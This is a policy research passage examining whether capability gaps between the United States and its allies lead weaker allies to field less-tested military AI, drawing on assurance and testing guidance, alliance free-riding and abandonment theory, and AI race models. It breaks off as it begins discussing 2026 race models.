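# Do capability gaps inside alliances push weaker states to field less-tested military AI?

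## The question and how a case can answer it

Military AI is software, most of it now built with machine learning, that armed forces use to find targets in sensor data, guide drones, plan operations and defend networks. The United States is ahead of its allies in this field and expects to fight alongside them. A capability gap is the difference between what the leading ally's forces and a weaker ally's forces can do. A weaker ally is one that is behind the leader in the capability at issue, though it may be large and rich. Nobody has settled whether such a gap pushes weaker allies to give their troops AI systems with less testing than they would otherwise require.

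Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, acknowledged the capability gap on 8 September 2026, when he told a cybersecurity summit in Washington that allies and partners "are behind". He said they lack the resources, experience and scale of the United States, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. He also said US officials tell allies which of the Pentagon's own mistakes wasted time and money, and steer them toward a different approach. By his account, this is working with several NATO members, several Asian allies and the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

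According to The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026), the Pentagon had committed roughly $800 million through contracts with four AI companies, and no European defence ministry has an AI budget on that scale. In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, US forces used the Maven Smart System, their main software for combining surveillance data and managing targets, to help strike more than 1,000 targets. That was ten times what they could have managed before they had Maven, according to an estimate in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

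Concern about the effect on allies predates Stanley's speech. In 2024 the White House ordered US security agencies to adopt AI faster. Ali Plucinski, an analyst at the risk-intelligence firm RANE, then told The Japan Times that other countries would probably feel pressure to give their own agencies the same tools, for fear of falling behind in preparedness. Pressure to adopt AI leads to less testing only through several steps, any of which may fail.

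### A classifier in the snow

Suppose a weaker ally owns a drone with an image classifier, software that picks out tanks in video. The developers trained the classifier on desert footage. The army then sends the drone to a brigade in a snow-covered forest, next to allied troops.

Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces to exchange data and fight together. In the example, it depends on whether the drone's detections reach the ally's command screen in a form the ally's software can read, and soon enough to be useful. NATO's *Interoperability* gives a wider official definition: the ability of allies to act together "coherently, effectively and efficiently" to achieve their objectives, which covers doctrine and procedure as well as cables and data formats. DSCA, the US agency that manages arms sales to foreign governments, lists both a broad definition and a narrower technical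 one, in which systems or their users can exchange information directly and satisfactorily. Neither sense requires allies to own the same equipment, as NATO said explicitly in an earlier version of its policy page. A demand for interoperability can therefore leave a state free to choose its own product and its own tests. Interoperability also doesn't make the data correct, so if the drone's classifier mistakes a snow-covered tractor for a tank, every ally on the network receives the error.

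Assurance is the evidence that a system works as intended, and fails tolerably, in the conditions where it will be used. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from Stanley's office, defines it as "grounds for sufficient confidence" that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. The definition also requires that the system operate within its defined scope and that the confidence hold throughout the system's life. Scope is the problem when a system tested on desert images is used in snow, because even an excellent score on those images is good evidence only about its performance in deserts.

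Assurance comes from testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, defines all four. A test checks one function against a pass mark (does the software label this image a tank?). An evaluation combines many tests with experimental use to reach an overall judgement. Verification compares the system with its specification, and validation compares it with what the user needs. The desert classifier could pass verification if the specification covered only daylight and range, but fail validation because it didn't work in winter, when users also needed it.

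Something close to this has happened with Project Maven, the programme that led to the Maven Smart System. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, cites Bloomberg's figures that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while the software did so about 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in snow. These figures are too old to reveal much about the current system, but they show how much a change in the weather can affect a result.

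### Why a passed test proves less for AI

Testers can describe a conventional weapon's performance envelope in a few lines. A howitzer's might include its minimum and maximum range, precision and rate of fire. Inside the envelope, behaviour changes smoothly, so testers can infer a good deal about how the howitzer performs at twelve kilometres from results at ten and fifteen. Where behaviour changes sharply, as it does for aircraft near the speed of sound, testers can usually anticipate the change from physics.

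Machine learning breaks this pattern. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that a very small change in input can produce a sharply different output. Failures can occur intermittently throughout the operating envelope, not just at its edges, and in most cases no theory predicts where. Testers who sample a few conditions and interpolate between them will therefore tend to overestimate how predictable the system is. For example, a classifier might do well in fresh snow and at dusk but fail when the two are combined. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. To measure the worst case, testers should search for failures, using each result to choose the next trial.

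How well a system works also depends on its training data and how closely they resemble the place where it will be used. A working group of the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* project says that building models in test environments cut off from real ones is a significant risk.

Old test results also do not carry over to an updated system. Retraining the classifier on winter footage may improve its performance in snow but worsen it in deserts, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive that binds British defence projects, requires developers to test both existing and new behaviours after every update. Dstl advises the same after any change to the data, algorithm or computing hardware. Even without an update, sensors wear and battlefields change, so Kapusta and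 colleagues make a system's assured status conditional on continued revalidation.

A state can thus end up with too little evidence without cancelling a test. It can skip the retest after an update, or it can buy a system that the leading ally has tested thoroughly elsewhere and accept those results as its own. Relying on an ally's results is probably the most tempting shortcut for a weaker state in a hurry. On paper, the UK Ministry of Defence prevents this by requiring projects to analyse and address any differences between the environment where the evidence was gathered and the one where the system will be used.

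### The suspected chain

The argument that alliances lower testing standards starts with a capability gap opening between allies. The leading ally, or the alliance as a body, demands that the weaker ally catch up or connect its forces. The weaker ally then rushes to adopt an AI system and cuts testing to save time. Its troops receive a less-assured system, meaning one fielded with less test evidence than the state's own normal rules would require.

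A capability gap does not have to lead to a demand from the alliance leader, and a weaker ally can ignore a demand and let the leader provide the capability, which alliance research calls free riding. A weaker ally can also hurry without being asked because it fears abandonment, the failure of an ally to give the support it promised. Plucinski warned of pressure that likewise needs no request from Washington, because it comes from comparison with other countries. ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), by three researchers linked to an Estonian think tank, gives another reason for haste. It argues that European allies must be able to use AI in defence without the United States, and so must deploy it faster, but also safely.

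The step from haste to reduced testing looks weakest. Kapusta and colleagues argue that speed and rigour are compatible, because much of the delay in fielding AI comes from uncertainty about what a developer has to prove. If the claims, evidence and approval points are settled at the start, they argue, the work goes faster without cutting tests. They are describing how the process ought to work, and a ministry with a deadline may not follow it. But their argument is enough to show that a programme can be both hurried and well tested.

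Alliances can also lead to more testing. The United States, Canada and Britain ran joint experiments on AI for battle management, which the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) describes as testing and refining the software together. Stanley's coaching could have a similar effect if it helps allies avoid mistakes in testing, though he does not address this in his reported remarks.

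### Four questions for each case

A case supports the chain only if the answer is yes to the first three of these questions and no to the last.

1. Was the state behind its ally in the capability at issue?
2. Did an alliance demand precede the decision and shape it?
3. Did the state reduce testing below its own norm?
4. Would the same thing have happened without the alliance?

Whether a country is behind has to be judged capability by capability, and budgets are a poor guide. Ukraine has a fraction of the money of the Five Eyes countries, as The Next Web points out, yet its forces have used cheap autonomous systems effectively by adapting them every few weeks. A country might trail the United States badly in command software but match it in small drones. If that country rushed a small drone into service, the cause was something other than a capability gap.

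To count as evidence, an alliance demand needs a date and specific content. In November 2026 Dylan Browne, head of NATO's communications and information agency, urged faster adoption of military technology so that capabilities are ready before a conflict starts, according to EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption*. A speech like that reaches every member, so it cannot explain why one rushed and its neighbour did not. A force target, a deadline tied to a joint deployment or an allied data standard written into a contract would be much better evidence, provided the document predates the decision. Ministers have good reason to cite NATO when they announce purchases they wanted anyway, so a press release that mentions the alliance should count for little.

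This report compares a state's testing with that state's own norm, because a common outside standard would not distinguish states whose standards were already low from states that lowered them. A country that fully complies with loose rules has not given way to pressure. If the government loosened the rules just before the purchase, the comparison is with the earlier rules. Even a strict norm can allow some flexibility. British projects must demonstrate an AI system across the whole range of conditions it is designed for, including realistic edge cases, and must show that it behaves safely outside that range. But in the cover note to its directive, the UK Ministry of Defence calls the document in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. A British unit could therefore receive a system with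 incomplete evidence and a compliance plan without anyone breaking the rules. Testing would count as reduced if the plan was missing, or if the project dropped trials that similar British projects had carried out.

A system is less-assured, in the sense used here, only when it is fielded without adequate tests. Fielding means giving a system to operational units, as distinct from ordering or trialling it. Critics of defence purchases often confuse this with buying an immature product or buying quickly. A ministry may order the snow classifier as a prototype, perhaps to run trials and find faults, and keep it in a test unit until it passes. It may also buy a mature product quickly, signing the contract in six weeks. Even a purchase that takes ten years can end with soldiers using a system that nobody tested in winter.

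NATO's version of Maven got initial security accreditation in six months and full approval in a year, while the same step can take 18 months on US networks, according to *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 study by Probasco, Mayo and Kahn for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. This speed doesn't show how well anyone tested the software's suggestions about targets, because security accreditation concerns whether a system is safe to run on a network. Delay is a risk too, and Dstl warns that without sufficient assurance a force may use a system too soon, while it is unsafe, or too late, when the opportunity has gone.

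The testing question is the hardest of the four to answer because test reports are often secret. A ministry that publishes nothing may have tested thoroughly or hardly at all. Auditors' findings, answers to parliament, contract terms and the time between a system's delivery and its issue to units can provide some of the missing evidence.

Asking what a state would have done without the alliance means considering other reasons it might have hurried. A state on Russia's border would have reason to hurry even outside NATO. A minister may want drones to display before an election. A government may buy early to keep a national manufacturer in business. Comparing the case with a non-member under the same threat, or with the same ministry's handling of a purchase unrelated to the alliance, helps assess all of these explanations.

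The leading ally's own low standards are a rival explanation that is harder to distinguish from the capability gap. ICDS describes a United States that increasingly puts speed first, and Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. A weaker ally that adopts a thinly tested American system along with its limited test records inherits the lack of testing. The gap may have led the ally to that supplier, but did not make it cut any testing. The weaker ally should test less than the leader does for a comparable system if the gap is the cause, and about as much if the problem is inherited.

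Direct research is thin. The closest is the CSET study, which examines how AI software could help coalitions share a picture of the battlefield, choose targets, release information and translate, and what stands in the way. It found mainly political and bureaucratic obstacles, along with allies who want "sovereign AI" because they doubt American suppliers and American support. Allies therefore seem more hesitant than eager to rush, but this does not show whether they test less. The evidence on testing consists of theory about alliances and technology races, and individual cases. A well-documented case can show that the causal chain held once, or at which step it broke, but six cases cannot show how often it holds. The sample also probably over-represents troubled programmes, since programmes tend to leave a public record when someone has complained about them.

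## What alliance research predicts

The best-known economic theory of alliances predicts that a small ally will leave most of the defence spending to a large one. For military AI, that would mean fielding too little rather than too soon. Research on states' fear of losing their protector suggests the opposite, because this fear gives weaker allies a reason to act quickly and visibly. Neither theory covers testing, but together they show when an alliance could lead a state to skip it.

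### Why a small ally might buy nothing

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) wanted to explain why small NATO members spent a lower share of their income on defence than large ones. They treated the security that an alliance produces as a public good. A good is public if its providers cannot keep others from enjoying it, or if extending it to one more user costs almost nothing. Deterrence nearly meets both conditions. They pointed out that once NATO was defending Germany and France against a Soviet attack, defending Belgium as well cost almost nothing more.

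In an economic model of alliances, each government buys defence until one more unit would cost as much as it is worth to its own country. The government ignores the unit's value to its allies and treats any defence they provide as defence it doesn't need to buy.

An example with invented numbers shows how far this can go. Suppose each ally's benefit is v × ln(G), where v is how much the ally values security, ln is the natural logarithm and G is the alliance's total defence spending. The large ally has a v of 100 and the small one has a v of 20. One more unit of spending is worth v/G to an ally, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Each unit costs 1.

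Alone, the large ally would spend 100, the point at which 100/G equals 1, and the small ally would spend 20. If they formed an alliance and kept spending a combined 120, another unit would be worth only about 0.83 to the large ally, less than the 1 it costs, so the large ally cuts back until the total is 100. Another unit is then worth only 20/100, or 0.2, to the small ally, so it cuts back too. The large ally makes up the difference, and this continues until it provides all 100 and the small ally provides nothing.

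Joining the alliance raises the small ally's benefit minus its spending from about 40 to about 92, while the large ally spends the same as before. The alliance as a whole spends too little. Another unit is worth 120/G to the two countries together, so they would do best with a total of 120, but neither has a reason to pay for the last 20.

Olson and Zeckhauser got the same lopsided result for two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. In their more realistic version, free protection leaves the small country better off, and it spends part of the saving on defence. It then contributes something, but still less than its proportional share.

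If AI works like defence in this model, a weaker ally relies on the leader to supply image classifiers and targeting software. The ally ends up with too little AI, and if it fields none, it does not field less-tested systems either. The capability gap should also last, because the weaker ally gains little by closing it.

Olson and Zeckhauser allowed exceptions to their prediction that smaller allies free ride. In all-out war or exceptional insecurity, a country may keep up its own effort however much its allies provide, as Britain did between 1941 and 1944 while American strength grew. Free riding also weakens when a country's forces bring it benefits that its allies don't share, and a country on the enemy's border may value defence more than its size suggests. A state next to Russia that buys drones to guard its own frontier fits these exceptions better than the general prediction.

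### Do small NATO members free ride?

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on 1964 figures for 14 NATO members. They ranked the countries by gross national product and by the share of it spent on defence. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The United States spent 9.0 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Portugal, the second-smallest economy, spent 7.7 per cent, but it was fighting an independence movement in Angola, a conflict unrelated to NATO.

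That correlation weakened after 1967, when NATO adopted a strategy that relied more on conventional forces and less on nuclear retaliation, according to the literature review in Runje and Kotarski (2026), *Moving NATO Burden Sharing into the Future*. Troops defending one country are not available to defend another, so conventional forces are less of a public good than a nuclear deterrent. Economists responded with the joint-product model, in which the same spending yields some security that all allies share and some that only the buyer enjoys. Allies have less incentive to free ride when the buyer's private share is larger.

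Military AI probably includes both kinds of goods. A government willing to share a classifier can copy it to every ally at almost no cost, but interceptor drones that guard one air base protect little else.

More recent tests have produced different results. Pedersen, Ohrt and Svendsen (2023), in *Free riding in NATO after the Rise of Russia*, repeated the ranking exercise for each year from 2009 to 2019 and found a statistically significant correlation only in 2012. By 2019 it was practically zero, with Estonia spending 2.1 per cent of its GDP on defence and Germany 1.3 per cent. When they controlled for income per head, the correlation became significant in several years, but it disappeared when they also controlled for borders with non-members. They concluded that small allies do free ride, but less than the theory predicts.

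Plümper and Neumayer, in *Free-Riding in Alliances*, object to comparing levels of spending. The United States has military interests around the world that Denmark lacks, so it would spend a larger share even if nobody were free riding. They looked at how the growth of each smaller ally's spending responded to growth in American and Soviet spending between 1956 and 1988, and counted a country as a free rider if its combined response was less than proportional. Most of the smaller allies were free riders by this measure, but the smallest free rode no more than the middle-sized ones. Countries close to the Warsaw Pact free rode less, once Portugal was excluded as an outlier.

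*Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (Alley, 2021) examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with a small share of their alliance's GDP free ride.

Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024), in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, estimate that if all of a member's allies permanently raised their spending by 1 per cent, that member would cut its own by roughly 0.02 per cent at first and by a cumulative 0.21 to 0.31 per cent over 15 years. By this estimate, members do free ride on their allies' spending, but slowly and far from completely.

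These studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Estonia can spend a larger share of its income on defence than Germany and still spend slightly less than it would have without American protection. Runje and Kotarski found that the size of a member's economy predicted its military spending between 1990 and 2019, but this is weak evidence either way on free riding, because a richer country can afford a bigger defence budget whether or not anyone is free riding.

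The most relevant finding for AI may come from *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels* (George and Sandler, 2024). The paper splits defence budgets from 1991 to 2022 into categories and finds the most free riding in equipment, followed by operations and maintenance, then personnel. Drones and the software that guides them would fall largely under equipment, so this supports the prediction of too little AI. But the category also covers tanks and ships, and allies bought little AI for most of the period.

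After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States sent 20,000 more troops to Europe, which the Atlantic Council describes as an ideal moment for Europeans to free-ride. Yet Holcner's *NATO Members Spending Commitments and their Defense Burden* reports that average defence spending across NATO had passed 2 per cent of GDP by 2025, although the Czech Republic and others lagged. The rise is consistent with Olson and Zeckhauser's exception for times of great insecurity. It also came during years of American pressure, so it is unclear how much of it was due to Russia and how much to Washington.

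### Fear of losing the protector

Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that a large ally could do much about free riding. It could threaten to stop defending a small ally, but if the small ally then fell, the common enemy would be stronger. They thought the small ally usually had the better bargaining position, because the large one had more to lose by withholding its contribution.

If the small ally does not feel safe assuming this, its incentives change. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, describes states as caught between fear of abandonment and fear of entrapment, which means being drawn into an ally's conflict. In his account, an ally can abandon a state by failing to give promised support, leaving the alliance, or changing sides. Backing an ally firmly makes abandonment less likely but entrapment more likely.

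Allies face unequal risk because they depend on each other unequally. Snyder observed that NATO's European members relied directly on the United States for their defence, while the United States depended on them only indirectly, through its interest in containing Soviet power. He also noted that a vague commitment gives a state more bargaining power over its ally but deters the enemy less than a firm one. A protector can therefore get more out of its allies by leaving them unsure of its support.

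Pedersen and colleagues, drawing on Snyder and on later studies of small states, write that such allies "over-perform" in response, to show they are still relevant and worth defending. After the Cold War, NATO began to judge members partly by the forces they could send abroad, and many small members eagerly joined operations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, attention returned to defense spending as a share of GDP. According to Fox News, President Trump's repeated threats to reconsider American commitments turned this once obscure benchmark into one of NATO's main political measures.

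How the alliance measures contributions therefore affects which ones its members make. An ally that wants credit for its effort will favour contributions that its protector can easily see, and a new drone unit is much easier to see than the trials that preceded it.

In 1984 Snyder thought the fear of abandonment was weaker in NATO than in the alliances before the First World War, because the rivalry between the superpowers held NATO together. That rivalry is over, and Runje and Kotarski quote Trump telling allies, "If you don't pay up, I'm not going to protect you". Their review also cites work by Becker and colleagues, who found that when American presidents publicly shame allies over spending, it often backfires.

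### When the protector sees only the fielding

The following example, which is this report's own and uses invented numbers, combines the two theories. A small ally is deciding whether to field an AI-guided drone. Doing so would secure membership benefits worth 40 to the ally, for instance because it values its protector's help at 400 and believes that fielding the drone cuts the risk of abandonment by ten percentage points.

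Fielding the drone costs the state 20, and testing it properly costs another 15. The tests save the state only 5 in avoided failures, but they are worth 20 to its allies, whose troops will fight beside the drone and use its data. The alliance as a whole gains 25, more than the tests cost. The state counts only its own 5, so it has reason to skip them. This is the same problem Olson and Zeckhauser described, with test evidence as the public good.

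| The small ally's choice | Net gain if only fielding is visible | Net gain if benefits depend on test evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Field nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Field without testing | 40 − 20 = 20 | −20 |
| Test, then field | 40 − 20 − 15 + 5 = 10 | 40 − 20 − 15 + 5 = 10 |

If the protector can see only whether the drone is in service, the small ally fields it untested, because it gains 20 that way, compared with 10 if it tests the drone first. If the protector gives credit only for systems with test evidence, the small ally tests the drone, because it gains 10 by doing so, compared with 0 if it fields nothing.

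In this example, fear of abandonment explains why the state fields the drone, but not why it skips the tests. It skips them because running tests that nobody else could see would leave it 10 worse off, and that loss would be the same if the membership benefits were worth 100 instead of 40. Its own testing norm was already low, so it would skip the tests just as readily for a drone it bought for purely national reasons.

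An alliance can push a state below its own norm only by adding to the burden of testing, as a deadline can. Suppose testing has a benefit of 5 and the trials a burden of 3, while missing a deadline loses the state 12 in goodwill. The state would test without a deadline, because 5 is more than 3, but not with one, because the total burden would be 15. An adoption target such as NATO's 24 months could have this effect if allies judge loyalty by it. Race models, which mostly concern rivals, attach a similar penalty to delay.

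Demanding test evidence has a drawback too, because the state may respond by fielding nothing. With membership benefits worth 25, the state would still gain 5 by fielding an untested drone if the protector only counted drones. If the protector required test evidence, the state would lose 5 by testing and fielding one, so it would field none. The alliance would avoid an untested system but might have a free rider instead.

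How much the state itself would lose if the drone failed also matters. If failures could kill its soldiers or bring down its government, testing might be worth more than 15 to it, and it would test even with nobody watching. An imminent attack increases the potential loss but also makes waiting more dangerous, so the example doesn't show whether a state on the front line will test more or less than one far behind it.

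### What research on AI in alliances adds

Neither of two studies of uneven AI adoption among allies predicts that the weaker ones will test less. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) expects AI to divide alliances into "haves" and "have-nots". Building military AI takes money, skilled people and a defence bureaucracy able to absorb new technology, while many of NATO's poorer members were still replacing Cold War equipment. He compares this with the 1999 air war over Kosovo, when a few countries carried out most of the campaign because many allies had few precision-guided weapons and often lacked the training to use them. If AI becomes essential in war, allies without it will contribute less, and those with it will complain. The weaker allies would then be much more like Olson and Zeckhauser's small ally than like a state rushing to field AI.

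Data is the other obstacle in Lin-Greenberg's account. A classifier that finds missile sites has to learn from many images of them. Allies store such images in different formats on separate classified networks, and contractors treat some of the data as their property. Governments often share finished intelligence reports instead of raw images, because raw files can reveal what their sensors can and cannot do. But the reports generally leave out the technical data that an AI system needs. If allies do pool their data, an enemy can corrupt the records of whichever member protects them least, and the errors then spread to the other members.

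Lin-Greenberg applies this to developing and operating AI, but the same shortage of data would also hamper testing. A ministry that cannot get its ally's images cannot check how well a classifier works on them. A weaker ally could therefore have little evidence of how well its AI works, even if it did not rush testing.

He writes that enemies could inflame fear of abandonment with faked videos of allied leaders, but he does not present that fear as a reason to buy AI. Some of his evidence suggests that allies will hold back from adopting it. In one survey, 72 per cent of Germans and 74 per cent of South Koreans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. He also notes that Estonia gained influence in NATO through its expertise in cyber warfare. A small state that wants to be useful in that way needs a reputation for competence, which a badly tested system could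 damage.

Konaev and Chahal (2021) argue in *The Path of Least Resistance*, a CSET brief, that because the United States is ahead in AI, allies will adopt it at different speeds and to different extents, which could make it harder to fight together and weaken the alliance's cohesion. They propose starting with logistics and maintenance, such as software that predicts when vehicles will need repair. Mistakes there usually do less harm than in weapons, commercial products are easier to adapt, and testers can measure performance against clear standards.

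The brief also recommends using AI logistics tools in joint exercises, where allies can see how the tools perform in uncontrolled conditions, which tend to expose their weaknesses. British and American defence laboratories had been working together on partly self-driving supply convoys since 2016. The brief offers advice rather than a forecast of what allies will do, but it treats the capability gap as a reason to test together. Konaev and Chahal add that allies are particularly interested in common standards for the safety and security of critical AI systems. They and Lin-Greenberg wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and neither study considers how much testing an ally will do when it is buying weapons to meet an immediate threat.

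## What race models and experiments say about those who are behind

Race models are mathematical descriptions of competitors who can get ahead by taking less care. In most of them, a competitor cuts safety when losing would hurt it badly and it has a realistic chance of winning. A weaker ally of the United States may meet neither condition, because it loses little if American forces field a working AI system first and it may be too far behind to beat them. The models therefore suggest that a capability gap between allies does little to reduce testing unless being behind carries some further penalty. Experimental evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind is weak.

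### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. They say the model can also describe other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

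A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if another team does, and everyone gets 0 after a disaster. The e stands for enmity, the loss a team feels when another wins safely. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, while an e of 1 makes a rival's safe win as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader can then be up to 0.2 safer than the laggard, the team behind, and still win. The laggard compares two options:

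- If it lets the leader win at safety level s, it gets (1 − e) × s.
- If it overtakes, it has to set its own safety just below s − 0.2, so it gets about s − 0.2.

Overtaking is worthwhile for the laggard if s − 0.2 is greater than (1 − e) × s, or s > 0.2/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without making overtaking worthwhile, so it sets its safety at the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

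Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach this formula as a special case of a more general model. They add that the laggard's safety is 1 − e times the leader's. With a gap of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
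| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0% |

The laggard always plans to take less care than the leader, but it loses the race, so it never builds its unsafe system. Its willingness to take risks still forces the leader to take risks too.

In the model, a wider gap makes both teams safer. With e at 0.25, widening the gap from 0.05 to 0.2 raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.8 and the laggard's from 0.15 to 0.6. This is the opposite of the suspected effect, in which a capability gap leads to less testing.

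### Why allies should have little reason to race

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technology and merging rival efforts into joint projects. Alliances already do much of this.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to firms that promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives away half of its gains to causes that every firm values as highly as its own victory, e falls by half. With a gap of 0.2 and an initial e of 0.5, this raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. Letting allies use an alliance leader's AI has a similar effect, because they lose less by not having built it themselves.

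If a weaker ally does cut safety, one of two possible reasons under the model is an adversary. A state that fears a Russian attack has an e close to 1 toward Russia, and the capability gap that matters is its gap with Russia.

Allies can also compete for the benefits of alliance membership. Enmity in this model measures how much a state loses if another fields a system first, so it can be high even between allies on excellent terms if the winner gains their protector's favour. For example, suppose two allies want to host the same American brigade, and Washington will choose whichever fields a compatible drone first. If losing the brigade is half as bad as a disaster and the capability gap between the allies is 0.05, the one ahead sets its safety at only 0.1.

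Allies in the model can therefore be reckless, but the reckless ones are similar in capability and competing with each other. The size of America's lead over both of them does not affect their recklessness.

### When a laggard gambles

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, everyone chooses once and the race ends. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time, in which two states gradually learn about a technology and decide in each period whether to use it or wait until they understand it better. Because waiting gives a state time for tests, this is the closest of the race models to a decision about fielding a less-tested system.

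Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of moving up a level in every period. It can use the most capable version of the technology its knowledge allows, which is also the riskiest, or a less capable version that it understands better. At the third level, the technology is completely safe. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by e.

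A laggard at level one has only one version, so it must use that version at full risk or wait. If it catches up to level two, it can use the level-one version more safely.

An example with invented numbers shows how enmity (e) affects this choice. Suppose a state is certain to lose if it waits, while using its immature system gives it a 10 per cent chance of winning and a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Compared with losing, winning leaves it better off by e and a disaster leaves it worse off by 1 − e. Using the system is worthwhile if 0.10 × e is greater than 0.05 × (1 − e), so e must be above one third. With e at 0.9, the state gains 0.09 from the chance of winning and loses 0.005 from the risk of disaster. With e at 0.1, it gains 0.01 and loses 0.045, so it waits.

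In the full model, the laggard gambles on its immature system if enmity is high and the system has a good chance of working. If the system is hopeless, the laggard waits, however much it hates the leader. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace in which runners far behind give up and runners who are level have less need to cheat. The runners most likely to cheat are slightly behind, close enough to win but only by cheating.

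They also apply this to allies. If the United States were developing a new weapon, they write, Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up, but an adversary such as Russia might. They infer this from the model and offer no evidence about British procurement.

States may still gamble when enmity is low if the system is fairly safe. In one illustration, enmity (e) is 0.3. Each use of the laggard's version has a 50 per cent chance of ending the race, whether in victory or disaster, and each use of the leader's most advanced version has a 95 per cent chance. If the risk of disaster from each use is below about 17 per cent, both states use their most advanced versions. Slightly above that level, the laggard can hold back.

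Making a technology a little safer can raise the overall danger by persuading a cautious state to use it. Economists call this risk compensation. Test results from the leading ally might have this effect on a weaker one. A ministry that would have refused an untested targeting system might accept one with some American test data, although nobody has tested it in the conditions where the ministry's own troops will use it.

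### What each side knows about the other

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the trade-off between safety and speed but let luck partly determine who wins. In their model, decisiveness is how strongly a small lead affects the chance of winning. If decisiveness is low, cutting safety does little to improve a state's chances, so states take more care. If it is very high, the state with the better score almost always wins, and the model becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues describe.

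One race model compares cases in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or both sides'. When states know both, those that discover they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close may abandon safety to win. In one illustration with an enmity of 0.9, knowing both sides' capability is more dangerous than knowing just one's own, but only in highly decisive races. When states know only their own capability, the weakest take the least care.

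A weaker ally that can see how far ahead the United States is should have less reason to rush than one that has to guess. Secrecy between allies could weaken this effect, but secrecy matters little if the ally doesn't mind losing.

The historical examples in the paper fit the argument, but they are too few to test it. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, and the United States, believing it was behind, rapidly built up its own. By contrast, most states that could build nuclear weapons have not raced to do so, which Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute partly to how visible the gap is. These cases involve rivals or states without nuclear weapons, not one ally trying to keep up with another.

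Emery-Xu and colleagues say that the United States presumably would not have taken the risks of the Manhattan Project if Britain, rather than Germany, had been building the bomb. They add that enmity can be low even between bitter rivals when little is at stake. States have little reason to take large risks for a slightly better fighter jet or tank, because coming second does them little harm. Many military AI projects also have low stakes, such as software that sorts drone video somewhat faster.

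The basic race model assumes that only the winner uses its technology. This assumption fits alliances badly, because the United States and a weaker ally can both field drones, and either country's drones can fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues also study a version in which the loser's safety affects the risk of disaster. In that version, each state invests less in safety because it gets only part of the benefit, much as the small ally in the earlier example had little reason to run tests that mainly helped others.

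This matters more when enmity (e) is higher. If nobody knows anyone's capability and both sides' safety counts equally, each state's safety falls to 1 − e/2 of what it was when only the winner's safety counted, provided both safety levels are below the maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls by 45 per cent when e is 0.9 and by 5 per cent when e is 0.1.

This result depends on allies caring about each other's success almost as much as their own, and a ministry that counts only its own casualties and budget does not meet that condition.

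### What the 2026 models change

Three models from 2026 concern firms or states building extremely powerful AI, so they apply less directly to drones and command software. In one of them, the competitor that is behind has a reason to hurry even when the leader slows down.

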